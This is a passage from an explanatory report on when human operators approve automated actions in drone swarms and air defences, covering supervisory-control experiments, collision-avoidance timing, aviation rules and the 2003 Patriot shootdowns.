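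The score ran from 0 to 1,000. Operators earned points for destroying the right targets and checking the damage afterwards, and lost points for hitting wrong targets, flying through threat areas and returning late. Scores were clearly lower in the harder session (p = 0.001). The difference between the four versions fell short of the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.076). In the easier session, all four did about equally well. In the harder one, the active group scored below the other three, which did not differ significantly from one another.

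The group whose computer did the arming and firing did not reliably outscore the group that did everything by hand. Mitchell and colleagues still rate the super-active version as best on several measures, and with only three users per version, a real advantage could easily have gone undetected.

#### Wrongly destroyed targets

Commanders occasionally cancelled a target by chat message, and an operator who missed or forgot the message could destroy the cancelled target by mistake. Each operator had about three chances to make this mistake in the harder session and two in the easier one. In total, operators destroyed seven cancelled targets in the harder session and one in the easier session.

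People with the super-active version made more of these errors than the passive and active groups. They had fewer things to do and gave the best answers to questions about the current situation. But they were no better than the others at predicting what would happen next, which is necessary for avoiding a wrong strike. The computer checked that an aircraft was at its assigned target, armed and within its time slot, but to veto a wrong strike in time, the operator had to link it to a chat message from several minutes earlier.

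Cummings and Mitchell suspect automation bias, the tendency to accept what a computer does without looking for evidence against it. *Automation Architecture* cites the 2003 Patriot shootdowns as an example of the same failure. Cummings and Mitchell conclude that a right of veto may be unsuitable for weapons, even if it raises overall performance, and more suitable for reconnaissance. The advice is sensible, but this experiment gives it little support. The manual group also made more errors than the two middle groups, even though nobody in it could have relied on a computer to fire. Eight errors among 12 people are too few to rank four versions, and the differences between them were not significant.

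#### Two ways of coping with overload

In the harder session, some operators reached what Cummings and Mitchell call cognitive saturation. They stopped combining information correctly and lost track of which task was most urgent.

Some operators narrowed their attention to fewer aircraft. One dealt with only two at a time, missed three targets and let one aircraft stray briefly into a dangerous area. Others tried to keep up with all four. One of them left an aircraft circling at a target for nearly five minutes before he noticed, routed another through a threat area and missed six targets. He eventually sent two aircraft home and carried on with the rest, but he had already lost much of the mission. Cummings and Mitchell report that temporarily focusing on fewer aircraft generally worked better, though they describe only these two cases in detail.

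If an overloaded operator copes by attending to fewer aircraft, per-action approval causes delays because the neglected aircraft wait for a decision. Under a veto, those aircraft carry on, so the operator loses control of some strikes. It is hard to say which rule suits an overloaded operator better without knowing what the aircraft are about to do.

### Why the strike simulation is a poor test of approval

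Cummings and Mitchell report that consent produced the worst performance in their simulation, in contrast to Ruff's 2002 study, where it came out best. The contrast depends on counting their active version as a form of consent, a label that fits it poorly. The active version suggested schedule changes but left users to arm and fire every weapon, while the super-active version armed and fired the weapons and made no schedule suggestions. A difference between the two groups could come from who acts by default, which task the computer helped with, or both.

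The experiment cannot compare approval with a veto because it omitted level 5, at which the computer would have prepared each shot and waited for the operator to approve it. Mitchell and colleagues say they left this level out because it was similar to level 6, which may have been reasonable for a study of waiting times.

The active group also scored low because of how its operators used forecasts. Operators could ask commanders to move a target's time slot if an aircraft was going to be late or if they wanted to spread out their work. A request made 15 minutes ahead was almost certain to succeed, and a last-minute one was certain to fail. The active version highlighted future periods when several aircraft would need attention at once and suggested slots to move. Its forecasts were fairly dependable for the next five minutes but much less so for 10 to 15 minutes ahead. Operators under pressure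 treated all the forecasts alike, and the resulting requests increased the workload they were meant to reduce.

In the harder session, the active group asked for more delays than the others. Cummings and Mitchell call this difference significant, although its p-value of 0.065 was above their own threshold of 0.05. Their explanation is still the most plausible one available, because the passive group used the same timeline without the forecasts and did better. If it is right, a designer could fix the problem by changing the display, without changing the operator's authority.

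The experiment is relevant to approval because software that gives an operator more options or earlier warnings can create unnecessary decisions. Someone designing an approval screen for a swarm would be tempted to add both features.

### How many vehicles people controlled in different experiments

In *Automation Architecture*, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues tried to reduce the influence of single experiments' peculiarities by comparing the largest number of vehicles that one person had controlled effectively in each. They then estimated how much the software did in the navigation and mission loops, in addition to flying the vehicles, which it did in every experiment.

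The comparison's nine rows cover fewer than nine studies, because three of them are conditions of one experiment by Dixon and colleagues (2005) on small drones. Ruff's two papers share a row. Another row is a study by Hilburn and colleagues (1997) of air traffic controllers, who handled aircraft with pilots on board. The other rows come from work by Dunlap (2006) on armed drones, by Lewis and colleagues (2006) on munitions that search an area for targets, and by Cummings and her co-authors.

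| What one person controlled | Navigation | Mission decisions | Most vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone without aids | Manual | Manual | 1 |
| Small drones with an autopilot | Consent | Manual | 2 |
| Small drones with automatic alerts | Manual | Consent | 2 |
| Ruff's simulated aircraft | Consent or veto | Consent | 4 |
| Dunlap's armed drones | Consent | Consent | 4 |
| Armed drones attacking air defences | Consent | A choice of options, or consent | 5 |
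| Search munitions | Fully automatic | Consent or veto | 8 |
| Tomahawk cruise missiles | Fully automatic | Consent | 12 |
| Airliners under air traffic control | Veto | Not applicable | 11 |

The numbers of vehicles that people managed form two clusters. With consent in the mission loop and some help with navigation, people managed four or five. In the second cluster, they managed between eight and 12. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues write that this second cluster appears only when operators have a right of veto in the navigation loop or the mission loop.

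The Tomahawk row, from Cummings and Guerlain's experiment on redirecting missiles in flight, does not fit that description well. It has the highest number in the table, yet operators still had to approve mission decisions. They did not have to approve routes, because the missiles did all their own navigation. The search munitions also navigated without human help. In Ruff's experiment, operators sometimes had a veto over the aircraft's navigation, and the number is only four.

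This suggests that approving routes limits operator capacity more than approving the mission's goals does. An armed force could then require a person to approve each attack and still assign a dozen vehicles to one operator, provided that the vehicles planned their own routes. The valley example also supports this, since route changes and deconfliction made up 35 of the 40 requests a minute.

This is less certain than the table suggests. A cruise missile flies fast, in one direction, and does not come back. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues note that this leaves little time or fuel for human involvement beyond choosing a goal, so each missile probably generates few requests under any rule. A drone that circles over a town for ten hours could need far more mission decisions, and requiring consent for each one might then limit the operator's capacity.

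The numbers were also obtained in different ways. Ruff's participants never tried more than four drones, so four is a lower limit on what they could have managed. Dunlap tested four, six and eight drones and settled on four. The figure of five is a prediction from a model in which the best number is between two and four once fuel, missed targets and delays are included. Most of the studies relied on expert observers to judge whether performance was acceptable, and their standards can vary between laboratories.

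The levels of automation are even less reliable, because Cummings, Bruni and colleagues assigned them afterwards to experiments that others had designed for other purposes. They call their own assignments approximate. They also merge levels 4 and 5, so "consent" in the table covers approvals that take very different amounts of time. All of the experiments were simulations with one operator, and none of the drone studies mixed different types of vehicle. The comparison also assumes that the search munitions could detect targets and divide up the work among themselves, although no such weapon was in service in 2007.

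Even so, the table includes a case of one person controlling 12 missiles. This is strong evidence that approving mission decisions is not enough by itself to limit a person to four or five vehicles.

Dunlap's study also gives reason to be cautious about relying on consent. The operators could accept a plan, reject it or propose another, and the plans were usually right. At higher levels of automation, the operators came to accept plans automatically and killed more of the objects they were supposed to spare.

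### How often software should ask

In these experiments, events in the mission largely set the pace of the operator's decisions. In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) varied the pace directly. Cummings, How and colleagues describe the set-up in more detail in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, and use part of the same data to ask what the human contributed.

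One person supervised two unarmed drones, an armed drone and an unmanned boat as they searched for moving targets, tracked them and destroyed the hostile ones. The vehicles divided the work by auction. Each vehicle bid for a task according to how much the task would improve its own plan, and the highest bidder won. Four vehicles could share out ten tasks this way in under a second. Decentralised control of this kind is hard to combine with required approval, so the designers ran a copy of the planner at the ground station. It showed the operator which tasks a new plan would include, and the operator had to approve the list before the vehicles could bid. The vehicles decided which of them would do each task and by which route, but firing a weapon needed separate approval.

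An unanswered prompt did little harm because the vehicles kept following the last plan the operator had approved. This default is less disruptive than hovering, and it can be used whenever the old plan is still safe to follow.

The planner could produce a new plan about every ten seconds, but the experimenters held plans back so that a button lit up and a sound played every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Each of 31 people did three ten-minute sessions, one at each interval. They could compare the old and new plans at a glance, as shapes that filled with colour according to how much each plan would achieve. They could also drag extra tasks into the plan to see whether the tasks would fit.

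Cummings, Clare and Hart found that rapid replanning could overload operators and make the whole system perform worse. Operators who ignored the prompts and often made new plans at times of their own choosing added to their own workload and got poorer performance from the vehicles, much as the active group in the strike simulation had done with its delay requests.

Only nine of the 31 participants consistently followed the instruction to look at new plans when the software prompted them. These nine did significantly better than the others. They tended to play more video games than average, and none had military experience. Participants with military experience tended to dislike unmanned vehicles. With samples this small, the pattern is only a hint, but it would be a problem for armed forces if it held, because their operators will mostly be military people.

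#### Judging a plan and merely approving it

Cummings, How and colleagues then compared the nine operators with a "perfectly obedient" one, who ran the simulation 27 times, opened every plan when prompted and deliberately approved it unchanged, usually in less than half a second. This operator fully satisfied the approval rule but contributed no judgement. The nine changed about 30% of the plans and could also send vehicles to search places that the software had neglected.

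Human judgement improved the search. The nine participants found up to 50% more targets than the obedient operator, and they found more at every prompt interval. They also covered up to 30% more ground when prompts came every 30 or 45 seconds, but not when they came every two minutes. Human judgement made no measurable difference to tracking, which the software already did well. It also didn't change how many hostile targets the team destroyed, because an armed drone followed each one until permission to fire arrived.

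The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the nine, because the researchers picked them out afterwards and they were the best performers of the 31. The obedient operator was also not allowed to order extra searches, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from correcting plans during approval and how much from steering the vehicles between approvals. But the size of the gap is evidence that approval can improve a mission when people use it to change plans, and that automatically saying yes adds very little.

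#### Choosing the interval

Among the nine, prompts every 30 seconds were associated with less ground covered and fewer targets found than prompts every two minutes. Results with prompts every 45 seconds were about as good as those with the longest interval. These comparisons are tentative because the overall test found no significant effect of the interval.

Overload is an unlikely cause for these operators. Their utilisation averaged 44%, well under the usual limit of 70%, although that figure excludes time spent watching. Cummings, How and colleagues offer another explanation for a similar trend under the obedient operator. The vehicles searched when they had no assigned tasks, so less frequent plans gave them longer to search before the next batch of tasks arrived. Frequent approval can therefore reduce performance even when the operator has time for it, because each new plan may interrupt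 work that was going well.

The right replanning interval depends on the task. *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* found that when operators could set the rate themselves, more replanning led the team to destroy more targets but track them less well. Vehicles can't deal with a new target until the next plan is approved, but a vehicle that is already tracking a target does better without interruption. Cummings, How and colleagues had found that the interval had no effect on the number of hostile targets destroyed, so the finding that more replanning increases that number needs more support.

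Letting operators choose the rate is an obvious remedy, and most of them did change it when they could. The reports disagree about whether the starting rate influenced their choices. According to the report on replan alerts, people favoured particular intervals whatever the starting rate. Clare, Maere and Cummings, in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, found that the starting rate significantly influenced the rates people chose for the rest of the mission. If Clare and colleagues are right, whoever sets the default also determines much of the workload, even when operators can adjust the rate.

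## Approving navigation and collision avoidance

The earlier experiments suggest that one person can direct more vehicles when the vehicles navigate for themselves. Whether a rescue service or an armed force should allow this depends partly on whether a person could answer navigation requests in time and on what can go wrong on a route nobody reviewed.

### How a swarm keeps its vehicles apart

Much swarm steering goes back to a method for animating birds. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, was looking for a way to show a flock on screen without scripting the path of every bird. He gave each simulated bird, or "boid", three rules, which later writers usually call separation, alignment and cohesion. In order of precedence, they are:

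1. Separation: steer away from neighbours that are too close.
2. Alignment: match the speed and heading of neighbours.
3. Cohesion: stay near the neighbours.

In Reynolds's boids model, the separation rule uses only the neighbours' positions, and the alignment rule uses only their velocities. Alignment also helps prevent collisions, because boids flying at the same speed in the same direction are unlikely to collide soon. Coordination emerges from the rules, but Reynolds complained that he spent a lot of time trying to get flocks to move as he intended.

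Real drones have inertia, lose radio messages and often have separate destinations, so they need more than these rules. In *Decentralized traffic management of autonomous drones*, Balázs, Vicsek and colleagues (2023) flew 100 drones back and forth between random points on a circle of 125-metre radius, with no central controller. Each drone broadcast its position, velocity and destination ten times a second. Its onboard computer added up three terms: a push away from drones that were too close, a correction toward the velocity of drones that threatened a collision, and a velocity toward the destination that kept clear of the neighbours' projected paths. No drones collided, but they occasionally came dangerously close, and Balázs and colleagues advise anyone repeating the flight to use a larger avoidance distance.

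The computers sent each autopilot a new velocity 20 times a second, or 2,000 commands a second across the fleet. Any of these commands could include a small course change to avoid a collision. A rule that required approval for "each avoidance manoeuvre" would first have to define where one manoeuvre ends and the next begins.

In simulations at constant density, the drones made equally good progress whether there were 100 or 5,000 of them. The number of dangerously close encounters rose about 270-fold, more than the number of drones, which rose 50-fold, but much less than the number of possible pairs, which rose about 2,500-fold.

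Planners can also prevent conflicts in advance by reserving space. Two drones can't collide if they keep to different altitudes, fly routes that never cross, or pass the same crossing at different times. Drone light shows work this way, and according to Balázs and colleagues, the largest have used more than 5,000 drones on pre-programmed paths, with no conflicts to resolve in flight. A person can review such a plan without time pressure before take-off, but wind, faults or changes to the mission can make it unusable. Recalculating every drone's path in flight is hard. The largest swarm with real-time central planning that Balázs and colleagues knew of had 20 miniature drones, flown indoors and located by a motion-capture system.

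The two methods work well together. The 100 drones flew in two layers 14 metres apart. In the simulations, each drone chose its layer by its heading, so drones in the same layer met head-on less often. In crowded airspace, three layers worked better than one, but increasing the number to five helped less. An operator could approve such layers once and leave the remaining conflicts to the drones.

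### Three seconds to avoid a collision

If two drones fly straight at each other, each at 15 metres a second, the distance between them shrinks by 30 metres a second. When they are 90 metres apart, they have three seconds before they collide.

The manoeuvre itself takes part of that time. If both drones brake at 6 metres per second squared, the limit in Balázs and colleagues' simulations, each travels 18.75 metres before it stops. Together they need 37.5 metres, so they must start braking within (90 − 37.5) ÷ 30 = 1.75 seconds. Swerving leaves about the same time, 1.7 seconds, because one drone accelerating sideways at the same rate needs 1.3 seconds to move five metres. Climbing can take longer. The drones in the field test climbed at 1.5 metres a second, so they would need more than three seconds to rise five metres.

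The request must cross the radio link, the operator must decide, and the answer must cross back, all within those 1.75 seconds. Hussein and colleagues cite research in which people needed up to seven seconds to return to a task after an interruption. An operator who was already watching the two drones would be faster because they would not have to switch tasks. Link delays also vary widely. In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) tested remote control of a swarm with a delay of ten seconds each way to imitate harsh conditions. The table shows how far apart the two drones would have to be when the software detects the conflict.

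| Who decides | Delay before braking | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Onboard computer, with the one-second delay that Balázs and colleagues assumed | 1 second | 67.5 metres |
| Operator who needs seven seconds, with no link delay | 7 seconds | 247.5 metres |
| The same operator, with ten seconds of link delay each way | 27 seconds | 847.5 metres |

From 90 metres, the onboard computers stop the drones with 22.5 metres to spare. The operator is too late even with a perfect link.

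The software could request approval sooner if a ground station tracks every drone, but drones that learn about each other by radio may not detect a conflict any earlier. In Balázs and colleagues' fleet, reception began to degrade beyond about 80 metres. Earlier warnings are also less reliable, because either drone may turn for some other reason before the two meet. The operator would then spend time approving unnecessary manoeuvres.

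Slow approval can also cause collisions. In *The Design Challenges of Drone Swarm Control*, Saffre, Hildmann and Karvonen (2021) describe two drones hovering 100 metres apart that try to move to 50 metres apart. Each approaches at ten metres per second and starts braking, at ten metres per second squared, only when they reach the target distance. They overshoot to 40 metres, back away and keep oscillating. If they had to wait two seconds for permission to brake, they would cover another 40 metres between them and collide. Better software would brake earlier, but the right moment to request permission would depend on how long the operator was going to take.

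A planned detour, by contrast, leaves enough time for a person to review it properly, provided that few other decisions are waiting. If smoke blocks the route three kilometres ahead, a drone flying at 15 metres a second will reach it in 200 seconds. The slow link takes up 20 of those seconds, the interruption seven, and solving the problem 81.5, the average for Cummings and Mitchell's participants. About a minute and a half remains.

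### Neglect benevolence

An operator with plenty of time can still harm a swarm by intervening too often. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues introduced the term "neglect benevolence" for this in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency* (2012). A single robot usually does worse the longer its operator ignores it, but a swarm may do better for a while because its members need time to settle after one command before they can make good use of the next.

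In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence*, 21 people each guided 40 simulated ground robots around a 100-metre by 100-metre area to find 40 hidden targets. A target counted as found only when at least six robots detected it at once, so the swarm had to stay together. Each robot misread the operator's heading by a random amount, and the robots corrected the error by averaging their headings with their neighbours' every two seconds. Each new heading command brought the errors back. The operators could also tell the robots to spread out or close up to a suitable spacing, but doing this early interfered with the averaging.

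Everyone completed three missions: one without delay, one with the ten-second delay each way, and one with the same delay plus a display that predicted where the robots would be when a command took effect.

| Average per mission | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands given | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |

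Connectivity is a mathematical measure of how well the robots stay linked to their neighbours. It was significantly higher in both missions with a delay, when operators waited to see a command's effect before giving another. Frequent commands gave operators more control over where the swarm went, but the swarm held together less well.

The results for the mission itself are less clear. People found the most targets in the mission without delay, where they also intervened most. With the predictive display, they gave about a third fewer commands and found almost as many targets, and the difference in targets was not significant. Frequent commands therefore helped them little, but the experiment doesn't show that such commands made them find fewer targets.

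In *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (2014), Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues proved that neglect benevolence exists for a class of linear systems, which have especially simple equations of motion. They also gave an algorithm for finding the best moment to intervene. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (2015), Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues found that participants learned with practice to intervene close to the best moment, and that displays showing how far the swarm had settled could help.

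Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall's *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems* tested how much influence an operator should have. The study simulated 100 robots that chose a site the way honeybees choose a nest, by scouting, reporting back and recruiting one another. Left alone, the swarm picked the best site in 34% of trials. Thirty-six people then tried to help by placing beacons that attracted robots. One group could place eight beacons at a time, a second could place only one, and a third could place one but had software limiting how many robots responded to it.

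| Correct choices out of 12 | Accurate map | Best site missing from map | Site quality mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight beacons | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| One beacon | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| One beacon, with limits | 9 | 4 | 5 |

Operators with eight beacons did best when their map was wrong, apparently because they sent robots to check it. When the map was right, they did worse than those with one beacon. The swarm never reached a decision in four of the twelve trials with eight beacons and an accurate map. Ashcraft and colleagues observed that some operators prevented a decision by constantly placing beacons. With only 12 trials in each condition, the difference between six and eleven correct choices was not statistically significant, but the best amount of influence depended significantly on the quality of the information.

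Swarms did better overall with human help than without it, so the results are a better argument for changing when people are asked than for leaving them out. Operators spent most of their time persuading the swarm to settle on a site. Ashcraft and colleagues suggest that letting operators make the final choice would have saved much of that time with little effect on accuracy.

All these experiments tested commands, which are not quite the same as approvals. An immediate approval lets the swarm do what it was about to do anyway, but a late one is closer to a new command, because the software calculated the proposal for positions the drones have since left. According to Verbruggen, repeatedly ordering a partly scattered swarm to regroup can scatter it further. If fifty drones each wait for a separate answer, some will turn while others fly straight on, and the swarm may never settle. None of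 these studies tested that directly.

### When the radio link fails

Jamming blocks both the drone's request for approval and the operator's answer. A drone that needs approval must then hold its position, return home or follow some default, and each option has drawbacks.

A drone with rotors can hover while it waits for approval, but hovering drains its battery and makes it an easy target. A fixed-wing drone must keep moving to stay in the air, so it circles, which takes room. If drones hold until they receive approval, an adversary can also stop the whole search by jamming their radio link to the operator.

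Returning home is common in civilian systems. Balázs and colleagues' drones had a fail-safe that flew them back at a safe altitude or landed them at once, depending on how serious the fault was. This works well over a test field, but a drone that lands in a war zone may be captured by the enemy. When many drones return at once, they also converge on the same place along routes nobody has approved, while operators can't approve maneuvers to avoid collisions.

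The third choice is a default action for when no approval arrives. Continuing with the last approved plan, as in the replanning experiments, works until that plan stops being safe. A more permissive default would let the drone carry out whatever it had just proposed. The approval requirement would then apply only while the link worked, so the enemy could remove the requirement by cutting the link.

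Whichever option designers choose, the drones must still avoid one another when the link is down, so developers have to make collision avoidance work safely without human approval. Requiring approval when the link works would not save them that effort, and it would slow the drones' reactions.

In *Designing for Doctrine*, Enloe argues that military swarms should treat lost links as normal. He compares a drone to a pilot in formation, who doesn't need an order to avoid hitting the leader. A drone with inertial navigation, an up-to-date map and an altimeter could reach its destination and return with some loss of precision, which he thinks is worth accepting. He bases his argument on US Air Force doctrine and has no trial to support it.

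Jamming can also disable collision avoidance. Balázs and colleagues' drones relied on satellite positioning and radio messages from their neighbours. At six metres a second, a drone travels 12 metres during two seconds without a message, about the distance the simulated drones tried to keep from each other. The onboard computer can estimate where a silent neighbour has gone, but only if the neighbour flies straight. Drones that must work under jamming therefore need cameras or another way to sense each other directly.

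### What civil aviation leaves to the machine

Commercial aviation has long limited human approval of collision avoidance. Airliners carry a system, TCAS, which communicates directly with nearby aircraft and instructs the crew to climb or descend. Pilots usually fly the manoeuvre themselves, but international rules require them to follow the instruction even if an air traffic controller orders the opposite. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew obeyed a controller's order to descend instead of its TCAS instruction to climb.

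TCAS can rely on pilots because it warns them early. Its designers allow about five seconds for the crew to react, and airliners normally fly far enough apart to make that possible. At the closing speed in the example above, the gap between two drones would shrink by 150 metres in five seconds. A swarm could spread out to give a person time to approve each manoeuvre, but it would then need far more airspace.

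American rules for supervising many drones are about to change. Since 2016, the existing rule, Part 107, has limited small commercial drones to flights within the pilot's sight, except under waivers and exemptions (AIN, 2026). It also forbids one pilot to fly several drones at once without a waiver. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a replacement for longer flights, Part 108, in August 2025. The final version went to the White House's regulatory office on 10 July 2026 (Harrison, 2026) and was still under review on 3 December (Ryan, 2026).

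The proposal puts approval mainly before the flight. Operators would need approval for the area where they intend to fly and would normally stay below 400 feet, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. The training company Pilot Institute says an operations supervisor would have final authority over all of a company's drones. *New FAA Regulations*, by the training company Drone U, describes the flight coordinator's role as tactical oversight. The supervisor and coordinator would oversee flights and could intervene, but the proposal does not require them to approve each swerve.

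The most contested part of the proposal, according to DroneXL (2026), is the right-of-way provision, which would change which aircraft yields when a drone and a crewed plane meet at low altitude. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* reports that the FAA reopened comments in January 2026 on this provision and on those for detecting and avoiding other aircraft. Whichever aircraft has to yield, the result would be a general rule that engineers can build into software. Balázs and colleagues simulated a similar rule, in which a drone with priority kept about five metres from the others and they kept about 12 metres from it, so they did most of the avoiding.

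The European Union has no direct equivalent of Part 108. Its drone regulation, 2019/947, sorts flights by risk, and most flights beyond the pilot's sight require a risk assessment and permission from a national authority. The authority can examine how one person will supervise several drones before it grants permission. The regulation uses the term "autonomous operation" only for flights in which the remote pilot cannot intervene, so a drone that swerves by itself is not autonomous under the regulation if its pilot can still take over.

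In both systems, the machine acts on its own in the last seconds before a possible collision, while people remain responsible for where and how the flight takes place. Both designs assume, however, that other aircraft are also trying to avoid a collision and that nobody is shooting.

### When a detour is a serious decision

Most route changes are harmless compared with firing a weapon, but the consequences of a detour depend on what lies along it.

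The eastern route around the smoke might cross a border. Verbruggen warns that even an unarmed swarm that strays into foreign airspace could look like an attack, because the other side may not be able to tell whether the drones carry weapons. The software can locate the border, but it can't easily judge how a nervous neighbour would react at the moment. Crossing a border needs care even in peacetime. Daleo (2026) reports in *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* that a new FAA programme will examine cross-border drone flights, among other subjects.

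The detour might also pass over a crowd, because the smoke that closed the planned route may have driven people east as well. Twenty drones would then fly over them, and any of the drones could fail. The proposed Part 108 treats flying over people as a special risk, and would give more freedom to do it to certificated operators, who must meet stricter safety and training requirements.

In a war, the shortest detour might take the swarm within range of an air defence battery that will fire. The swarm could lose many drones, the wreckage could land on people below, and the shooting might start a wider exchange of fire. Requiring approval helps only if the operator knows about the battery. Ashcraft and colleagues simulated an operator who kept using beacons to call robots toward a good site without knowing that traps surrounded it. At least 80% of the robots were lost when the beacons had a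 strong influence, compared with no more than 21% when the influence was weak.

These cases are a good reason to have a person review some detours, but not all of them. The fifty drones in the earlier example request ten route changes a minute, which take up all of the operator's time at six seconds each. Suppose that one in twenty involves a border, a crowd or an air defence, and that only those go to the operator. The operator would then get one request every two minutes and could spend 81.5 seconds on it, enough time to look at the map and perhaps call someone. Utilisation would be 68%, just under the usual 70% limit.

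The weak point is that the software has to recognise which detours are serious. Borders rarely move, and an armed force may know where some air defences are, but a crowd can gather in minutes and appear on no map. The drones would have to detect it, or the operator would have to notice it without a prompt. Someone who doubts the software can do this has good reason to want more routes reviewed, though the swarm would have to be smaller.

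Last-second avoidance can cause the same problems on a smaller scale. A drone that brakes from 15 metres per second at 5 metres per second squared travels 22.5 metres before it stops, enough to cross a border it was flying right beside. Planning the route further from the border would prevent most such crossings. For the rest, someone has to decide before the flight whether avoiding a collision takes precedence over not crossing the border, because the operator won't have time to decide during the flight.

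## Approving defensive actions

Defensive actions range from a sharp turn, which does little harm if it proves unnecessary, to a missile fired at a crewed aircraft, which may kill a friendly crew. Some threats leave only seconds to respond. A single approval rule for all defensive actions will therefore be too slow for some or too permissive for others.

### Four kinds of defensive action

Suppose the drones in the valley detect an attack drone one kilometre away, approaching at 50 metres a second. The swarm carries small interceptors that fly at the same speed, and the operator wants to stop the attacker at least 300 metres from the swarm. The attacker gets that close after 14 seconds, and an interceptor needs six seconds to meet it there, so the operator has eight seconds to approve the launch. In the earlier queueing example, about half of the answers to defensive requests would come too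 late.

| Response | Time to decide | Cost of a mistaken response |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | A few seconds | Lost time, or a drone somewhere it should not be |
| Decoys and jamming | Seconds | Wasted decoys, or interference with friendly radio and navigation |
| Shooting down an unmanned threat | Seconds (eight in the example) | Wasted ammunition and falling debris, or deaths if the target had a crew after all |
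| Firing at a crewed aircraft or a position on the ground | From about ten seconds to several minutes in past cases | Deaths, possibly of allies or civilians, and perhaps wider fighting |

The times in the last row come from two disasters examined in *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021). The Iranian crew that shot down a Ukrainian airliner in 2020, killing 176 people, had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data. The crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* had about four minutes in 1988 before their captain decided to fire on an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board.

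Requiring approval for every response would often make evasion too late to help, while requiring none would leave software to decide whether to kill people. Giving each row its own rule, from automatic evasion at the top to mandatory approval at the bottom, would still require a person or software to decide first which row a threat belongs in. Shooting down a missile belongs in the third row because a missile has no crew, but in 2003 American Patriot units twice mistook aircraft for missiles and fired, killing three airmen.

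The harm from responding too late also depends on the mission. If the drones are only searching, the operator may lose some equipment, but if they are guarding a convoy, people may die.

### How existing air defences divide the decision

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the American advocacy group ARI, lists several weapons that can select and engage targets by themselves under defined conditions, including Aegis, Patriot and Phalanx. These three divide the decision between people and software in different ways.

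Aegis connects a warship's radars, computers and weapons. Its commander can set rules in advance for which objects the system may engage automatically, based on features such as speed, height and direction. The commander approves a class of targets before any appear, and the crew decides about the rest. How well this works depends on what the sensors can distinguish. According to Bode and Watts, Aegis on the *Vincennes* could not determine aircraft types, so the crew had to judge this themselves.

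Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it (management by consent). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (management by exception). *Army of None* (Scharre, 2018) adds that crews can choose the mode separately for each kind of threat and can abort a missile in flight in either mode.

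Patriot's designers took the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly, and the Army at first told units not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraqi ballistic missiles left too little time for a person to take part in each step. Hawley thinks the Army then became complacent. His main complaint is that the automatic mode is nearly all or nothing and gives operators few chances to influence an engagement once it has started.

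Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that defends a ship at close range. Once the crew enables its automatic mode, it fires at objects that meet its criteria. A missile flying at 300 metres a second would hit the ship five seconds after coming within the gun's 1.5-kilometre range. The crew therefore makes its decision when it enables this mode, and must keep friendly aircraft away from then on. The operators of a swarm searching a valley alongside rescue helicopters cannot clear the airspace as a ship's crew often can at sea.

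### The 2003 Patriot shootdowns

Early on 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004) gives the British inquiry's findings. The operators' screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for them. The computer's criteria for such missiles were very broad, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The battery also checked for a signal identifying the aircraft as friendly but received none, most likely because the Tornado's transponder had lost power.

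The crew had about one minute to decide, and launched a missile in self-defence. The Ministry of Defence does not name the firing mode, but its description of the crew launching the missile fits a mode in which the crew approves a launch better than one in which they can only veto it. It says the battery was operating "autonomously", meaning without a direct connection to its battalion headquarters, because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Flight International (2004) described this as "autonomous mode", which is easy to misread as automatic fire.

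According to *Army of None*, the person who approved the shot, a 22-year-old lieutenant fresh out of training, first asked other Patriot units by radio whether they could see the missile. None could, but their radars might have been in the wrong place. *Army of None* reports that the crew had only "seconds" to decide, but the inquiry's figure of a minute is more reliable. If they had used more of that minute, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found the crew had followed the rules of engagement and had not been negligent.

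The Army responded by requiring manual approval for shots at anti-radiation missiles. Units also kept their launchers on standby, so they could not fire until someone made them ready. On 2 April, Patriot missiles nevertheless destroyed an American F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot.

According to US Central Command's summary of the investigation, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Each one's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The summary does not include the firing mode or the time available.

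Hawley reports that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles when the officer directing them ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer only wanted to prepare, but in automatic mode a ready launcher would fire at once. Hawley and *Army of None* agree that there was no missile and that the computer had not mislabelled the jet. The radar had produced a false track, probably through interference, and the Patriot missiles found the F/A-18 when they searched for their target.

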